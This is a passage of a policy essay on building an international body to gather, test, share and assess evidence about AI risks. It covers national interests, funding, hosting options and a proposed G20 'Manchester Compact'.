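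Regular updates would catch such changes. Morse and colleagues suggest that each working group should publish a report and then update it six months later. At METR's latest rate, this would cut the growth between editions from tenfold to about threefold. But updates take work, and panel members have other jobs and limited funds. If they have to publish every six months whether or not anything has changed, the updates may be thin.

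The panel could commit in advance to revising its chapter on capabilities whenever the longest measured task length reached four times the figure in the last edition. If that length doubled every 3.6 months, a revision would be due after about seven months. If progress slowed to a doubling every seven months, it would be due after 14. A serious incident or a test result that contradicted a published finding could also trigger a revision. Because the panel would set the rule before anyone knew the results, a nervous government or an overworked author could not easily argue for delay.

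Triggers depend on good measurements, and METR warns that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error in the times recorded for humans could shift a task length by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would mostly cancel out if the panel compared old and new models on the same tasks, but changing the tasks between two editions could set off a fourfold trigger by mistake or hide a real rise. A test that has become too easy is worse, because its scores stop rising and the trigger never fires. The panel would therefore need a rule that losing a measure is also a reason to revise the chapter. Someone other than the chapter's authors, perhaps the UN secretariat, should announce when a trigger has fired.

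Most of an assessment does not need this treatment. Findings on employment, schools or water use change over years, because people and institutions change slowly even when models change quickly. The panel could keep those chapters on an annual or longer cycle. Governments also know most about these subjects and would have most to say about them, so a slower process with real government involvement, of the kind Pouget and colleagues wanted from the UN, would do the least harm there.

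## How national interests help or block the work

All of this work depends on governments and companies handing over information, and some of them have good reasons not to.

Their reasons differ from the ones that hold back climate policy. Suppose a country could spend $10 billion on cutting its emissions and prevent $30 billion of damage worldwide, $2 billion of it at home. The world would gain $20 billion but the country would lose $8 billion, so it has a reason to wait for others to act, which economists call free riding. It has much less reason to hide what it learns, because if a rival copies its cleaner way of making steel, both get a slightly cooler climate.

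AI safety suffers from free riding too, since any government can use a published test that another has paid for. But governments also want advanced AI to outdo their rivals in trade, intelligence and war. A full account of why a safeguard failed might show a rival how to attack the model or build a better one, so a government may keep the account to itself even if sharing it would cost nothing.

Two countries have most of the computing power that an international body would want to know about. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. If the United States stayed out, reports from the other countries could cover at most a quarter of this computing power, or a tenth if China stayed out as well. The supply of chips is also concentrated. ASML in the Netherlands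 makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan produces the chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs them. Each has at least 80% of its market, so a few governments can withhold equipment as well as information.

### The United States

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN AI Panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to the United Nations, the American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate anything, so the objection probably reflects a worry about what its findings might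 lead to.

The US government prefers voluntary commitments at home. Brookings reports that an executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release and rules out compulsory licensing. Abroad, the government prefers to deal with China directly and with friendly countries through Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and minerals. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was open in September to discussing "shared risks" with China. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him as wanting more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". The administration seems to object more to the UN as a forum than to exchanging information.

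American policy is less uniform than the vote suggests. California and New York have compulsory rules, the federal testing centre still belongs to the network of national institutes, and two American scientists sit on the UN AI Panel. In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States led the first UN resolution on AI, which had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. A future president could return to that approach, so an international body should avoid rules that make it hard for the United States to join late.

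### China

China presents the UN as the main place to govern AI. In 2024 its ambassador, Fu Cong, called it "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. After the vote on the UN AI Panel, China's delegate asked the members to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less money and expertise, as a "core issue". But China has also founded WAICO outside the UN. WAICO gives it more influence than it has in the General Assembly, and countries that train their officials through Chinese programmes may later buy Chinese technology.

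China is much less open to outside checks. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. This objection matters less for the many Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, but it applies fully to how developers trained those models and to any models they keep in-house.

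In July, experts at a discussion organised by Brookings said that Chinese companies talk about superintelligence much as their American competitors do, while official policy concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. They disagreed about whether Chinese officials take catastrophic risks seriously yet. That same month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. Joint testing may therefore be easier to raise with China than inspection.

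### Europe and other middle powers

The EU probably has the strongest interest in an evidence body. It has few frontier developers, so it would learn a lot from other countries' returns and reveal little in its own. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), its statement to the July meeting in Geneva, the EU complained that the political debate on AI was outpacing the evidence. It called for timely sharing of information and warned of a race in which developers pursue advances "at any cost". But the EU also wants to compete in that race, so it announced new public supercomputers and a "sovereign AI ecosystem" in the same statement.

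European governments do not always want strict rules for their own companies. Wilkinson and colleagues report that France and Germany lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models because they feared becoming less competitive. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

Other middle powers worry about losing access to American frontier models. According to Brookings, many Pax Silica signatories want assurances that they will keep it, especially since the US government held back the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Such governments may hesitate to support a UN scheme that the US dislikes. Middle powers also have their own disputes. Ukraine supported the UN AI Panel but abstained because the Russian expert on the list had links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

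### Developing countries

Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Developing countries make up most of the UN's membership, yet the UN AI Panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly developing ones, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

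They want different things. At WAICO's launch, Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, while Thailand's wanted help against online fraud and human trafficking, according to Caixin Global. Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional WAICO office, three weeks after the country had joined Pax Silica. Kazakhstan gains from having both blocs seek its support, and a new body would have to offer it something that neither bloc does.

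A UN committee vote in November 2026 showed how divided these countries are. Russia had proposed a resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions, and the full General Assembly is due to consider it in December. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives several governments' reasons:

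| Country | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The text favoured particular technologies and approaches |
| EU members | Against | It tried to influence the review of the Global Digital Compact before talks had begun |
| Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural |
| Mexico | In favour | But it wanted others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue |
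| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue |

Zambia's objection would be the cheapest to remove. Funding travel and staff for a few dozen small delegations would cost very little compared with a data centre, and it might gain more support for the UN's work than another declaration would.

### The companies

Leading AI companies have better access to heads of government than many countries do. In June 2026 executives from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Salesforce joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch. In July executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sat with presidents and ministers on a new commission of about 44 members set up by the UN's telecommunications agency.

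The companies' interests also vary. They split over the Paris Call, and Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which most large developers accepted. A company that already publishes detailed safety reports loses little from a rule that makes its competitors do the same. A company that gives away its model's weights has less to hide about the finished model, but it cannot withdraw the model after a warning. Almost all the companies would prefer one reporting form to a different one in every country, so an international body would have something to offer them.

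Wilkinson and colleagues think that commercial incentives discourage burdensome transparency and verification, because competition in AI rewards secrecy and speed. They also cite an estimate that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in four years. What executives agree to disclose is therefore better evidence of their position than the support for safety they voice at summits.

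### When sharing pays

Suppose two rival countries have each found a dangerous fault in their own AI models and must decide whether to tell the other. The invented numbers below show how much country A values each outcome. Country B's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3 | 0 |
| **A withholds** | 4 | 1 |

If B shares, A gets 4 by withholding and only 3 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 1 by withholding and nothing by sharing. A therefore withholds whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 1, though each would have had 3 if both had shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone does not solve it, because A would withhold even if it were certain B would share.

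Now suppose that withholding while the other shares is worth only 2. A's best choice then depends on p, the probability that B will share:

value of sharing = 3p

value of withholding = 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Sharing is better for A if 3p is greater than 1 + p, which means A must be more than 50% sure that B will share. Trust matters a great deal in this version, because two countries will both share or both withhold depending on which they expect of each other. If withholding while B shares were worth 2.5, A would have to be more than 67% sure. If it were worth 3 or more, sharing would not be the better choice even if A were certain that B would share.

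Several measures could lower the gain from withholding alone:

- **Reciprocity.** The body could give test software and detailed analysis only to members that file their own reports.
- **Less detail.** A general warning lets the recipient protect itself but gives a silent rival little to exploit.
- **Other sources.** If victims and employees can also report an incident, a government that hides it is more likely to be caught and embarrassed.

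Reciprocity should not apply to urgent warnings. If Brazil's government failed to file its reports, its hospitals would still need to know about a fault in the software they use, and a successful attack there could spread to other countries.

The body could also reduce the risk of being the only country to share. If it removed the reporting country's name, sharing alone might be worth 0.5 instead of 0. With the lower gain from withholding, A would then share if it thought B was more than 33% likely to share, instead of more than 50%. Anonymity would protect the United States or China less than a small country, because anyone reading about a fault in a frontier model could guess where it came from.

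The example leaves out repetition, which can make sharing worthwhile even with the original numbers. Suppose each country would respond to one withheld warning by never sharing again. By withholding once, A gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If the chance of another round is always more than one in three, the expected loss is larger than the gain. The threat of retaliation deters A only if B would find out that A withheld, which it often would not.

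In reality, the two countries also differ. American officials may think they have less to learn from China than China has to learn from them, which would make the payoffs unequal. Companies usually discover the faults and may hide them from their own governments. Third countries can suffer from a fault without any say in whether it is shared. The numbers are useful for comparing designs for a scheme, but they cannot predict what Washington or Beijing would do.

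### Trade secrets and export controls

Companies treat their training data, model designs and safety test results as trade secrets, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. Some of this secrecy keeps attackers from learning about unfixed flaws, and it can end once developers have fixed them. The rest mainly protects sales and has no natural end date, so a company might agree to disclose only if its competitors had to disclose the same facts on the same day.

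Export controls give governments another reason for secrecy. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has revised the rules several times since. If China reported all the AI chips running on its territory, American officials could compare the total with legal sales and Chinese production, and estimate how many chips had evaded the controls. China would then be supplying evidence for stricter controls. Reporting only total computing power, without chip makers or models, would reveal less, but American analysts could still learn something from it.

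The controls also make technical cooperation harder. American export law covers some software and technical information as well as equipment, so an American institute might need a licence to send test software to a Chinese one. The rules generally exempt published material, which is another advantage of starting with open protocols and open models.

Mistrust over the controls affects wider talks too. In 2024 Fu opposed American plans to restrict investment in Chinese AI and warned that they could split the world's technical standards. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that accusations of AI theft have added to the mistrust, but the experts they consulted still saw room for the two countries to cooperate on shared weaknesses, such as those in cybersecurity.

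Export controls do help measurement in one way, by giving customs officials and manufacturers a reason to keep careful records of where chips go. Those records make national returns easier to check.

### Leaving out the military

The General Assembly's 2025 resolution limits the UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue to "the non-military domain". The panel has therefore left autonomous weapons out of its report. It also regards the malicious use of chemical and biological technology as outside its mandate where military matters are involved.

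Leaving military uses out of the panel's mandate made it easier for governments to agree to the panel, which might otherwise never have been created. Several nuclear powers oppose even non-binding UN texts on military AI. In 2025 a General Assembly committee voted by 118 to 9 for a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command of nuclear weapons. France, Israel, North Korea and Russia were among those that voted against it, according to the United Nations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States did too. American diplomats complained that another text on military AI could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

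A reporting scheme limited to civilian AI would be hard to verify, because armed forces and civilians can use the same models, chips and data centres. If the body asked Marenia why it had reported 80,000 fewer chips than it imported, officials could say the missing chips belonged to the armed forces, and nobody could check. The scheme would also exclude one of the most alarming near misses of 2026, an American intelligence analyst's mistake over a Chinese cargo ship, even though the analyst used a chatbot. Under the American executive order of June 2026, the process for identifying the most sensitive frontier models is classified, which adds another barrier.

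A body could reduce the damage without asking for military secrets. Each return could state whether it leaves out military sites, so that readers would know when the total was incomplete. If a fault in a commercial model caused a military accident, the developer could report the fault to the body without mentioning the accident. Neither step would reveal what armed forces do with AI, and a government could still hide a large training run at a military site.

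### What each group might accept

The table below sets out what each group would probably accept or resist, judging by its votes, statements and circumstances.

| Function | Likely supporters | Likely resistance | A possible trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | The EU and countries without frontier developers | The United States, if the UN collects the data; China, on chips; companies, on compute | Members see others' detailed figures only if they supply their own |
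| Test | The network of institutes; China, for shared methods | Developers of closed models; both powers, on weapons | One joint test replaces several national ones |
| Share | Countries that depend on foreign models | Governments and companies that caused the incident | Prompt reporters receive protection and technical help |
| Assess | Nearly everyone | The United States, when the UN runs it | The assessors describe evidence and leave policy to governments |
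| Support participation | Developing countries and China | Rich donors, if the bill is large or includes access to frontier models | Training and staff in return for national returns |
| Negotiate | The leaders who signed September's call for a new institution | The United States; companies that fear limits | Begin with a duty to report |
| Verify | States that fear being deceived | China, on weights and training; the United States, on inspection of its companies | Check public and commercial records before asking for site visits |

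**Gathering** could progress without American consent. American and Chinese developers must notify the EU about the most advanced models they sell in Europe, so even if Washington sent no return, the EU could supply totals for those models, though not individual figures. The totals would leave out models that a developer uses only at home, so American and Chinese participation would still be very valuable.

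Testing offers the United States and China unequal benefits. American evaluators can download and examine most leading Chinese models, but Chinese evaluators can rarely see inside American ones. If a joint programme tested only open models, Chinese officials could fairly complain that it mainly examined Chinese products. American developers could address this complaint by allowing tests through ordinary customer accounts, which would not reveal their models' weights.

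The two powers could begin by sharing information about faults that threaten them both. They are much less likely to exchange details of a model's hacking skills, because their intelligence agencies might want to use those skills. The body could therefore keep a separate, voluntary route for reporting dangerous capabilities.

**Assessment** is the function where disagreement looks easiest to reduce. The UN AI Panel's co-chairs have declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. Keeping to that rule gives the United States less reason to object, and American scientists can contribute whatever their government's position. Developing countries could be harder to satisfy, because an assessment of frontier models alone would seem remote to a government worried about fraud or hospital waiting times. The panel can cover both frontier models and these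 everyday concerns with little political difficulty, though it would need more time.

The most useful bargain would give countries support in return for taking part. Developing countries want money, training and computing power, while the EU and the safety researchers want comparable data and prompt warnings. A fund could pay for statisticians and testers in countries that agreed to file a return each year, and neither side would have to accept the other's priorities. However, the American and Chinese blocs offer competing benefits, and a government could take their money without filing a return. The body would therefore have to keep its return short and offer help that does not oblige countries to buy from either bloc.

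**Negotiation and verification** are much harder to trade. Wilkinson and colleagues consider enforceable agreements politically untenable for both the United States and China currently. Middle powers and developing countries could agree among themselves on a duty to report, but it would directly cover only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest known clusters. They would gain practice in reporting and create an agreement that others could join. They could not limit frontier AI on their own, and their companies might complain about paperwork that American competitors avoid.

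### Whether it will take a crisis

Many people think governments will overcome these obstacles only after a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress may become possible only when inaction harms governments and companies too much to ignore. A serious failure could draw public attention, weaken the opponents who usually block agreements, and make coordination look necessary. They cite the nuclear conventions that followed Chernobyl and the stricter international rules for banks that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08.

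They do not want a crisis or think one guarantees good rules. In their view, whether a crisis leads to good rules depends on whether people see it as a shared danger, whether someone has the recognized authority to act, whether governments already have ways to coordinate, and whether the main players' incentives match. The opportunity also passes as attention moves on. They describe the response to COVID-19 as disjointed, and members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began.

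The Baruch Plan for nuclear control failed even though Hiroshima was so recent, which is a further reason to doubt that a crisis would produce an agreement. A crisis makes people want an agreement, but it does not supply terms that rivals can accept. An AI disaster could also fail to produce one, and if the United States and China each suspected the other of causing it, both might become more secretive.

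Governments have also made some progress without a disaster. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted the American resolution on AI and then a Chinese one, both by consensus. A year later it created the UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote. No disaster preceded the network of institutes, WAICO or the Paris Call either, although the breach at Hugging Face may have helped bring about the Paris Call.

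Political attention to AI has grown quickly. In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues called AI a peripheral concern for decision-makers, though they expected this to change within two years. It changed in about six months. At the UN's general debate in September, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights.

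Governments now pay much more attention to AI but still disagree about who should govern it. The General Assembly's consensus ended with the vote on the panel's members in February 2026, and November's committee vote was much closer. The votes are not directly comparable, since the last was on a Russian text that several countries opposed for procedural reasons, but they are enough to show the disagreement.

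None of the agreements reached without a crisis limits what a frontier developer may build or gives an outsider the right to check, so the crisis argument is fairly convincing for binding limits and verification. It is much weaker for gathering, testing, sharing and assessing, and it also gives governments a reason to start on those functions now. Wilkinson and colleagues find that responses to crises work best when they build on existing institutions, experts and monitoring, and they recommend drafting treaty texts in advance. Chatham House notes that some emergency procedures would not need prior consensus among states, and suggests extending those of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to market shocks caused by AI. After a disaster, leaders would give the problem their full attention for only a few weeks, and officials could not use that time well if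 they still had to agree on what counts as an incident.

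## Setting up the body and planning its first two years

Some organisation has to employ statisticians to collect national returns, people to write test protocols and an officer to answer emergency calls before anyone can agree on definitions or pass on a warning. Governments could give this work to the UN AI Panel's secretariat, the network of national AI institutes, or a new coalition that other countries may join later.

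### Choosing a host

The UN AI Panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has the strongest claim to legitimacy. Its 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and they include American and Chinese scientists. But its secretariat does not test models or compile statistics. Of the 21 people the panel lists as supporting its July report, nine were rapporteurs from UN agencies and departments, and the other 12 coordinated, raised funds, handled publicity or helped with drafting. The General Assembly would also have to pass a new resolution to widen the panel's mandate, and November's divided committee vote suggests that this would be slow.

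The network of institutes has the testers, and some of its members can examine models before release. But Kenya is its only African member, China is not a member, and the United States could probably block an invitation to China. Testers are also not statisticians, and a national institute may be reluctant to publish another government's failures.

A coalition could start soonest, because only willing governments would have to agree. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 32 states and the European Commission have signed the call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. The coalition would have some access to companies, since the EU can compel developers to answer. President Macron wants to make accepting the Paris Call's principles a condition of entering markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges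 Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

| | UN AI Panel and its secretariat | Network of national institutes | New coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | High | Low outside its ten members | Moderate, rising as countries join |
| Speed | Quick at reports, slow to gain new duties | Quick at testing guidance, slow at anything else | Quick |
| Technical skill | Strong scientists, few full-time staff | Strongest | Depends on staff lent by institutes |
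| Access to companies | What they volunteer | Models before release, for some members | EU law, government contracts, Paris Call promises |
| United States and China | Both have scientists on it; Washington opposes the UN's role | The United States is in, China is out | Probably neither at first |

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) favours small coalitions linked by the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Coalitions can avoid deadlock, but according to the article, a badly managed set of them would fragment AI governance further, and such an arrangement could not bind the United States or China.

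The best choice is probably a coalition that employs a small secretariat and leaves existing bodies to do what they already do well. The secretariat would collect returns and pass on warnings. The institutes would lend it testers and run joint tests, and the UN AI Panel would use the results in its assessments. This requires neither a new treaty nor a new General Assembly mandate, but it depends on three organisations cooperating with no one in charge of all three.

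The secretariat could sit inside an existing organisation, as the IPCC's does at the WMO in Geneva. The IPCC pays the WMO 300,000 Swiss francs (CHF) a year for administrative services, and the WMO and UNEP provide the secretariat's two senior posts. The OECD has the most relevant experience with AI, but China is not a member and many developing countries would see it as a rich countries' club. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has both the United States and China as members. It would be the better host if it supplied only offices, payroll and legal status and had no say over the content, though the United States might still object to placing the secretariat in a UN agency.

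A coalition's main weakness is that the United States and China, the two countries it most needs, might reject rules they did not help write. The founders could reduce this risk by offering American and Chinese experts places in the drafting groups from the start, whether or not their governments join. They could also promise to reopen every definition at the end of 2028, so that late members could still change the rules.

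### Staff and running costs

The IPCC (2026) told its members in March that it spent CHF 6.9 million from its trust fund in 2025. That figure excludes the work of its report authors, who are unpaid, and the separate support that 12 governments, including those of China and the United States, give its technical units (IPCC, 2025). A smaller venture, the International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), planned to raise its budget from €1.5 million to €2.5 million between 2024 and 2027, according to IPSP's *Partnership and funding*.

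Testing costs far more than assessment. In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The latest Budget added £500 million for a wider programme of frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

A body that writes protocols and leaves the testing to national institutes could therefore cost much closer to the IPCC than to a national institute. A rough budget might look like this, with invented but plausible unit costs:

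| Item | Assumption | CHF million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30 people at CHF 200,000 each | 6.0 |
| Joint tests | Four a year at CHF 500,000 each, for computing, translation and human graders | 2.0 |
| Support for national returns | Two officials in each of 40 poorer countries, at CHF 50,000 each | 4.0 |
| Meetings and travel | | 1.5 |
| Offices, security, software and hosting | | 1.5 |
| Total | | 15.0 |

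This is about twice what the IPCC's trust fund spent in 2025. Of the 30 staff, eight could work on returns, six on test protocols, six on incidents, five on support for countries, and five on law, security and administration.

Emergency cover would strain a team of this size. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or between five and six after allowing for holidays and sickness. This would leave the whole incident team little time for other work. Institutes in London, Ottawa and Singapore could instead cover roughly eight hours a day each, mostly during their own working day, which would cost less and free the central staff to analyse reports.

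The IPCC's finances show what happens when contributions do not match the work that governments have ordered. Contributions fell to CHF 3.8 million in 2025. The trust fund started 2026 with CHF 14.7 million, and the secretariat expected to spend CHF 8.8 million in 2026, 9.8 million in 2027 and 7.6 million in 2028. If contributions stayed at the 2025 level, the balance at the end of 2028 would be:

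14.7 + (3 × 3.8) − (8.8 + 9.8 + 7.6) = −0.1

The fund would run out before the IPCC finished its current assessment. Governments can prevent this by cutting costs or giving more, but an AI body with no savings would have much less time to persuade them to do either. Its founders should therefore pledge three years of funding before it hires anyone, and keep half a year's costs, CHF 7.5 million, in reserve.

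### How funding could compromise the body

The UN AI Panel's named donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy that grew out of a technology fortune. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel has not disclosed how much each donor gave or on what conditions. They do not claim that donors have influenced the findings. They want governments to pool their contributions so that nobody can match a donor to a particular output, and they want the members' declarations of interest published.

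They also want a firewall between the panel and its secretariat, because the UN office that coordinates the secretariat has its own policy agenda. The United Nations replies in its FAQ that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. That is a good rule, but outsiders cannot easily see whether staff follow it. The arrangement for the panel's three drafting assistants is more convincing. They answer to the panel for the text and to the United Nations University for administration, so the office with the policy agenda does not manage them.

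Every source of money has its own risk:

| Source | Threat to independence | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | A large payer can delay its dues; the United States owes 22% and China 20% | A reserve |
| Gifts from governments | Donors can favour certain subjects, or threaten to stop paying | Pooled pledges for several years, with amounts and conditions published |
| AI companies | They would be paying the people who examine their models | No direct gifts; governments could collect a fee from all large developers |
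| Foundations | Many owe their wealth to technology companies, and their interests change | A limit on each foundation's share and no say over topics |
| Lent staff | They may protect the employer they will return to | No work on their own country's returns or models |
| Free computing | The supplier could see private test questions or withdraw the service | Paid computing for sensitive tests |

Pooled donations from governments are a more realistic source of funding than the UN's regular budget. The regular budget would be the fairest source, since every member state contributes, but the two countries whose data matter most would owe more than two-fifths of it. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that the UN gave no new regular-budget money even to the Dialogue.

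Limiting each donor to 20% of the CHF 15 million would let the work continue if a donor disliked a finding and left. The largest possible gift would be CHF 3 million, which the reserve could replace for two and a half years. However, the founders would need at least five donors and might have to refuse part of a generous offer.

### Support for countries outside the discussions

The absence of 118 countries from the main discussions on AI governance, which officials often treat as a problem of fairness, also damages the evidence. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures cited by Global Issues. If the body mapped reported AI incidents now, the map would mostly show where investigators work. A warning sent to a country without an incident response team might also reach nobody who could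 act on it.

Tests have a similar gap. allAfrica reports that the UN AI Panel's brief on capacity-building, published on 22 November 2026, recommends testing AI in local languages to find where models fail or are unsafe. Models still perform much worse in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A test in English cannot reveal those failures, and institutes in rich countries have few staff who could grade answers in these languages.

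Getting governments to join the discussion is the easier part. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never joined a discussion on AI. But many of them have few resources for AI at home. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) found that 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024. Under its five-tier classification, countries in the lowest tier would need some computing power, data, skills and the ability to reuse existing models to reach the next. Private investors are unlikely to pay for this, because the returns are too low for the risk.

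The IPCC has tried to include poorer countries mainly by paying for travel, which takes up most of its trust fund. Travel money does not make up for the shortage of time and journals that Hughes found, and it is vulnerable to cuts. The most severe savings the IPCC's secretariat has considered would move every meeting online from 2027, which would most hurt people with poor internet connections. The trust fund would also stop paying to maintain the software and emission factors that countries use for their inventories.

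An AI body should therefore pay for people's time as well as their travel. The budget above would fund two officials in each of 40 countries, one to compile the national return and one to run tests and receive warnings. They would stay in their own ministries or universities, so the knowledge would remain in the country. Some would leave for better-paid jobs, so the body should expect to train replacements.

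The body would not need its own school. UNESCO already runs a six-month programme on AI ethics for officials from Africa and small island states, according to the ITU. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a UN-supported network of centres for building AI capacity, started by Saudi Arabia and Kenya. WAICO also plans to offer training. Officials could learn from any of these, provided they could then use the common protocol to reproduce a known score on an open model. A country could then accept Chinese or Western training without adopting that side's methods.

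### Shared computing after Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing through shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

How useful a pool would be depends on what countries want to do with it. Suppose ten Caribbean countries share 256 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, training the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example would take them:

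1.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ (256 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 56 years

Testing a model of the same size takes much less computation. If the model attempts 385 tasks and writes 100,000 tokens on each, at 2 × 10¹² operations per token, it needs about 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. Chips often run a model less efficiently than they train one, but even at 10% utilisation the pool would finish in about 50 minutes. Running every task ten times in each of ten languages would take three and a half days.

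A regional pool of chips would therefore not narrow the gap in frontier development, but it could let a region test open models for itself. The members would have to agree on who uses the chips first, who pays for electricity and repairs, and what happens when the chips become obsolete. A company that donated the chips might also gain customers who found it hard to switch suppliers.

Money for this could come from a Global Fund for AI, which a UN advisory body proposed in 2024. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), Guterres announced it as an initiative at the Dialogue in July 2026 and promoted it again in Bridgetown. The fund would rely on voluntary contributions, so it and the new body could ask the same donors for money. The two should divide the work early. The fund could pay for computing and general education,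 and the body could pay for the officials who file returns and run tests.

Small states also want some control over the systems they buy. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that a government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale". The body could draft a standard clause for government contracts that includes this right and requires the developer to report serious incidents to the buyer. Developers might give Barbados little attention if it asked for such a clause alone, but they would find it harder to refuse forty governments asking for the same one.

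### Guterres's deadline and the Manchester Compact

In Bridgetown, Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He wants it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and support for countries that need help applying them. The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

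Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said of the proposed framework before the summit, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own safety institutions. No negotiations were planned for the summit, although the organisers expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend.

Guterres also leaves office at the end of December. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that the Security Council had not chosen a successor as of early December. The General Assembly created the Dialogue, so a new secretary-general cannot abolish it, but Chatham House warns that it could become a lower priority. The one-year deadline is less secure than the Dialogue because it rests on a speech.

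Britain may provide a second route. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and will host the summit in Manchester, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four parts:

- People can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
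- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third parts would cover sharing and some verification. Burnham has also offered the British institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

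The G20 is more promising than the Paris Call because it includes both the United States and China. But it usually decides by consensus, so either country could reduce the compact to general principles. Most of the 118 countries would also have no seat of their own in Manchester. Britain could help with both problems by asking for two small commitments that do not mention the UN. Each G20 member would name an official who can receive an emergency warning at any hour, and would publish a national return by a fixed date in 2028. Other countries could then adopt the same commitments through the UN framework.

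### A timetable for 2027 and 2028

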